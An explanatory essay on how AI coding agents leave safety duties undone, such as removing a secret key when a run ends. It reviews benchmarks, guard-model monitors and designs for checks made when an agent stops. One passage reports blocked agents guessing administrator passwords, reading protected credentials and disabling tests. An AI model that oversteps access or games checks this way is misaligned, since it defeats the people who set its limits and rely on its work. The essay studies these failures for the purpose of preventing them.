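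Some of the newest tests concern deadlines that pass while nobody is talking to the agent. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that an invoice is due on Wednesday and comes back on Friday with another question. The agent should realise that the deadline has passed, but it can't know whether the user has paid. If the user hasn't, they still owe the money.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (November 2026) studies gaps of this kind, in which the date changes but nothing in the conversation mentions it, and tests whether the agent's reply takes the change into account. An earlier test, TIMEBench, also gives credit if the agent shows awareness of the expired deadline only in its reasoning, which the user may never see. The stricter standard of counting only the reply seems right for duties, since an agent that notices a missed payment but doesn't mention it has not helped anyone pay. Two other tests,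 PM-Bench and TriggerBench, check whether an agent that has agreed to do something at a certain time does it when a clock reaches that time.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so Garikaparthi's figures may overstate the problem today. Either way, designers can have the software that runs an agent count the minutes, include the time remaining in every message and stop the agent at the deadline. A forced stop limits the agent's time even if the agent can't track time, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the work.

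## Coding agents: duties due when the work ends

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, run commands and edit files. Suppose a company asks one to connect its website to a payment service. The connection requires a secret key, which works like a password. The agent copies the key into a configuration file, confirms that the connection works and stops. It had permission to use the key and did nothing forbidden. But the key is still in the file, where anyone who can read the website's code can copy it.

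In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to argue that researchers have paid too little attention to what agents fail to do. They use "obligation" to mean a required safety-critical action that the agent didn't perform. The duty to remove the key is an achievement obligation, triggered by the agent's own use of the key. Nobody set a deadline for removing it, but the obvious one is the end of the run, because the agent does nothing after that.

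### The end of a run as a deadline

The agent hasn't failed while it can still delete the key, but its run will end. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) present a language for rules about agents' behaviour, and they check a rule such as "every opened file must eventually be closed" only after the run. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) treat such a rule as "active" while a required response is pending, and as failed if the session ends without it. In a finite run, then, "at some time" means "before the end", so at the last step the agent can no longer say "I will later", as the smoker does.

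This makes the duty easy to judge but hard to enforce. Both frameworks can block an action that would permanently break a rule, but no single edit or command breaks the duty to remove the key. The agent breaks it by stopping while the key is still there, and a monitor that reports this afterwards is too late to prevent it. One remedy is to run a check when the agent tries to stop. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes such a check, which can send the agent back to work.

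The agent partly controls this deadline, as the driver controls the turn, because it normally decides when it has finished. A maximum number of steps guarantees that the work ends, but it may end before the agent has cleaned up, especially if the agent doesn't track how many steps remain. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only folder. In 98.6 per cent of these runs the agent found enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck, but about a third still used all 80 steps allowed. An agent cut off this way would leave behind any key it had planned to remove at the end.

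It isn't always clear when a run has ended, either. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out that an operation may still be running when the agent stops. In their test, a service acknowledged requests at once but carried some of them out up to a quarter of a second later. All 150 delayed requests looked like failures when the agent stopped and like successes soon afterwards. Similarly, an agent that asks the payment service to cancel a key and stops once the request is acknowledged could meet its duty slightly late, or not at all if the cancellation fails. Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed ten public testing protocols, six of which didn't state what happens to unfinished operations before scoring.

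The duty to remove the key should persist after the deadline, like the duty to pay an invoice, because the key is just as dangerous the next day. But the agent has stopped, so a person or another agent has to take over the duty. If someone has copied the key in the meantime, deleting it is no longer enough, and its owner has to cancel and replace it.

### How often agents leave duties undone

Feng and colleagues used the SusVibes benchmark, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), to estimate how common the problem is. Its 186 tasks come from open-source projects in which a programmer once added a feature insecurely and someone later fixed the vulnerability. The agent receives a request for the feature without security guidance. Functional tests then check whether the feature works, and security tests check whether an attacker could exploit it.

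Feng and colleagues ran agents based on two language models and kept only the runs that passed the functional tests. They used another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to classify each run that failed the security tests as involving a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both.

| Share of runs that passed the functional tests | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| failed the security tests | 75.82% | 80.77% |
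| contained a forbidden action | 33.52% | 30.00% |
| contained an unfulfilled obligation | 45.60% | 56.92% |

The last two figures for GLM-5.3 add up to more than 80.77, so at least 6 per cent of its runs had both faults. About 51 per cent of its runs were unsafe but contained no forbidden action. A monitor that caught every forbidden action and nothing else would have missed all of these.

The rates cover only working code, on tasks chosen because people had got them wrong, so they don't describe coding agents in general. The security tests also examine the feature the agent wrote, so they would probably not detect a key left in an unrelated file.

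The split between the two labels is less certain than the overall failure rate, because it depends partly on how the labeller describes a failure. If an agent writes a login feature that never checks whether a session has expired, we can say that it omitted the check or that it added insecure code. A labeller that preferred the second description would find more forbidden actions and fewer unfulfilled obligations. Feng and colleagues had engineers review the labels in their later benchmark, but describe no such review for these. Some separate evidence does suggest that omissions are common. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios and found that the stronger ones tended to use required tools too rarely.

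### Deleting a file and limiting a session

The study's examples include both achievement and maintenance duties, and some are hard to classify.

| What the agent left behind | What it should have done | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| a decrypted copy of customers' invoices | delete the file | achievement |
| a debugging tool running on a billing program | keep it on until the last query, then turn it off | maintenance, then achievement |
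| a "remember me" login that accepts expired sessions | make the server reject them | achievement for the agent, maintenance for the software |
| an exposed secret key | remove the key | unclear |

The invoices are the simplest case, since one deletion is enough. The agent needs the file until the last stage of recovering the data, so the duty has an earliest time as well as a deadline. The agent has to delete the file before a later job controlled by an attacker, which could read it, starts on the same computer, so the deadline isn't exactly the end of the run.

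The login example comes from a real run in which an agent added the feature to a backup program. The agent could have written the missing check once and finished. The check must reject every expired session for as long as people use the program, so the agent would have met an achievement duty by building something that performs a maintenance duty. If an update broke the check a year later, it would be unfair to say the agent had failed, because the duty would by then belong to whoever maintained the program.

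A duty to remove the key by the end of the run allows the agent to leave it readable until then. That may be harmless on a computer nobody else can use. On a shared computer, the agent's actual duty is to keep the key secret from the moment it starts using it, and deleting it at the end may be too late. Feng and colleagues look only at what remains undone when the agent stops, which suits the achievement reading. They would presumably count many breaches of maintenance duties as forbidden actions, such as destroying an encrypted backup the agent was supposed to preserve.

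### Actions that create and end duties

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) formalizes duties that arise from an agent's own actions. The situation calculus is a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. In the paper's main example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked. Locking it ends that duty but creates a duty to notify the manager. Walking to the door affects neither duty.

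They state three properties that duties of this kind should have, where *F* is the condition the agent must bring about:

- **Creation.** After the action that produces the duty, *F* is obligatory.
- **Stoppage.** If *F* is obligatory and the next action results in *F* being true, *F* is no longer obligatory.
- **Persistence.** If *F* is obligatory and the next action doesn't result in *F* being true, *F* is still obligatory.

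The table applies these to the key, with a duty to tell its owner in place of the duty to notify the manager.

| Step | Action | Duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the project | none |
| 2 | copy the key into a file | remove the key |
| 3 | test the payment service | remove the key |
| 4 | delete the key from the file | tell the owner |
| 5 | send the owner a message | none |

An agent that copied the key into two files would need a separate duty to delete each copy. Otherwise, deleting one copy would seem to settle both, as one payment did with the €50 fines.

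The stoppage property suits a duty to remove something but not a duty to keep something secret. Suppose the agent ought to keep the key secret, and the key is secret now. After any action that doesn't reveal the key, it is still secret, so under this property the duty ends after one step. The account therefore describes achievement obligations and would need a different rule for maintenance obligations.

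The duty to remove the key also has no deadline. If the agent stops after step 3, the duty is still in force, but nothing marks this as a violation. Kalala and colleagues leave marking such violations to future work. A designer could add an action called *stop* and record a violation if any duty is in force when the agent performs it. Since each action in the situation calculus has a precondition, the designer could also make *stop* impossible until the agent has removed the key.

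An agent that isn't allowed to stop can't miss the deadline, but it may not be able to finish. If the file has become read-only, the agent has a reason to look for a way round the restriction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, some blocked agents guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled tests. Every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck.

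Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share with improper attempts after that point from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. A better rule would therefore let the agent stop only once it has removed the key or reported that it can't. The report has to be good enough to act on, but Chen and colleagues found that 35.7 per cent of handover reports only partly described the agent's own progress and what it had checked.

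### Finding duties that nobody listed

Kalala and colleagues assume that someone has specified which actions create which duties. Coding agents rarely have such a list, so Feng and colleagues tested whether a guard model, a second model that monitors the agent, could work out the unfulfilled duties from the task and the record of the run.

Their benchmark, ObligationBench, contains 240 runs by agents that were fixing bugs, adding features or working at a command line. Half of the runs ended with at least one unfulfilled obligation, 339 in total, and half with none. The researchers collected 5,684 runs and used GPT-5.6-Sol to select candidates and draft the labels. Two experienced software engineers then independently reviewed 360 candidates, resolved disagreements and discarded ambiguous cases.

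The researchers also built their own guard model, ObligationGuard, by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 40,000 examples. GPT-5.6-Sol made each example by inventing a task with a fixed set of duties to leave undone, then writing a run that left them undone. The table compares ObligationGuard with four of the 14 existing models the researchers tested.

| Guard model | Unfulfilled duties found (recall) | Exactly correct lists | False alarms on clean runs |
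|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% | 20.83% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% | 4.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 15.34% | 0.83% | 26.67% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 21.67% | 10.83% |

Claude-Opus-4.8 had the best recall of any existing model but still missed about half of the duties. Llama-Guard-3-8B, which was trained to detect unsafe content, never listed a duty, so it raised no false alarms.

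Average recall across five models fell from 58.33 per cent for runs with one unfulfilled duty to 23.56 per cent for runs with five. The models found more duties per run in the second group, about 1.2 compared with 0.6, but the number they missed rose from about 0.4 to 3.8. No model produced a complete and correct list for any run with five duties, although there were only nine such runs.

Recall also fell from 42.82 per cent when at most four actions followed the first of these duties, to 25.48 per cent when more than sixteen did. The two effects may overlap, since a run with five duties is more likely to have an early one. Either way, a guard model is likely to miss a key used near the start of a long and complicated job.

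Feng and colleagues then tested whether finding more duties makes agents safer. They gave the 186 SusVibes tasks to an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B. When the agent first tried to stop, a guard model sent it a list of unfulfilled duties, and it could continue working. With ObligationGuard, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 6.5 per cent (12 tasks) to 15.1 per cent (28 tasks). A general reminder to recheck security raised it only to 8.1 per cent. Specific guidance seems to matter, but 22 of the 50 working solutions produced with ObligationGuard still failed the security tests.

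### When the list keeps growing

A deadline at the end of the run limits only the duties that someone has identified. An agent that doesn't know it should remove the key will stop without removing it, however strict the deadline. The agent could look for every precaution the task requires, but this search has no obvious end.

Suppose the agent deletes the key from the configuration file. Copies may remain in the command history, the test logs, last night's backup and earlier versions of the project. After dealing with those, the agent could ask for a new key, check whether anyone has used the old one, and check the computers of everyone who had access to it. Each step makes a leak slightly less likely or less harmful. The end of the run doesn't limit this work, because the run continues until the agent believes it has done everything required.

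Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that a long list of risks can make an agent's code less likely to work. They asked an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, to choose the relevant risks from a catalogue before writing any code. It chose an average of 7.2 types of risk per task, although the tasks had only 1.1, and it still missed at least a third of the real ones. The share of tasks with secure, working code rose from 11.8 to 14.5 per cent, but the share with working code of any kind fell from 57.0 to 50.0 per cent. When they named the real risk instead, the first share rose slightly more, to 15.1 per cent, and the second fell much less, to 55.4 per cent.

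Defining "required" by the harm a precaution prevents would help limit what the duty covers. Feng and colleagues' training scenarios do this by stating who could exploit a mistake and how. If the only threat is another job that can read ordinary files, the agent must delete the decrypted invoices but needn't overwrite the disk ten times. Somebody still has to decide which threats count, and the people who request features often don't know. The two engineers who reviewed ObligationBench started from the same draft, but they agreed on the complete list of duties only 82.2 per cent of the time before discussing their differences.

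### Missed duties and false alarms

Half the runs in ObligationBench are clean, but in practice the share is probably much higher. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 runs leave a duty undone. At the benchmark's rates, ObligationGuard would flag about 43 of these and about 103 of the 950 clean runs, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings would be false. Claude-Opus-4.8 would flag 47 of the 50 but also about 198 clean runs. False warnings may be less common in practice, because the benchmark's clean runs come from the same tasks as the unsafe ones and are probably harder to judge than ordinary runs.

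Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. If an exposed key costs the company £1,000 on average and a needless check costs £5, a warning is worth following even if only one in 200 is right. That seems a good reason to accept many false alarms about keys, but the same calculation would justify almost any cheap precaution against an expensive failure, and a maximiser would always have another precaution to take.

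Some false alarms also do more harm than a wasted check. An agent that deletes the decrypted invoices too early ruins the recovery, and one that cancels a key the website still needs stops customers from paying. In the trial with ObligationGuard, three working solutions stopped working after the guidance, and one secure solution became insecure. But sixteen insecure solutions became secure, so the guidance was worthwhile overall.

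The trial also limited effort by giving the agent guidance at most once per run. More rounds might have fixed more problems but would also have given the guard model more chances to invent new duties. Anthropic's documentation recommends a similar precaution for checks that send an agent back to work. Such a check can detect whether the agent is still working because of an earlier check, so a programmer can prevent the agent from running indefinitely.

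Some duties are easier to record when they arise than to find at the end. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record", in which the testing software makes an entry whenever an agent starts an operation or creates something that may outlast the run. An entry for the key would still be there a hundred actions later. The list would stay finite because it would contain only what the agent had started or created. But it wouldn't reveal the missing check on expired sessions, because the agent left nothing running to record.

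Designers can also remove the need for some duties. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that gives a coding agent temporary access to a file or tool and withdraws that access when the reason for it ends, for example when the relevant tests pass. In a controlled comparison, the system blocked all ten attempts to use the access after that point, while an otherwise similar system without withdrawal allowed all ten.

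Keys that expire automatically would apply the same idea to the payment service. They would be useful well beyond AI, since a survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public pages of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 2025. If a key expires after an hour, the damage is limited even if neither the agent nor its guard model detects the key still in the file. But someone could still use the key during that hour, and its expiry wouldn't delete a decrypted copy of the invoices.
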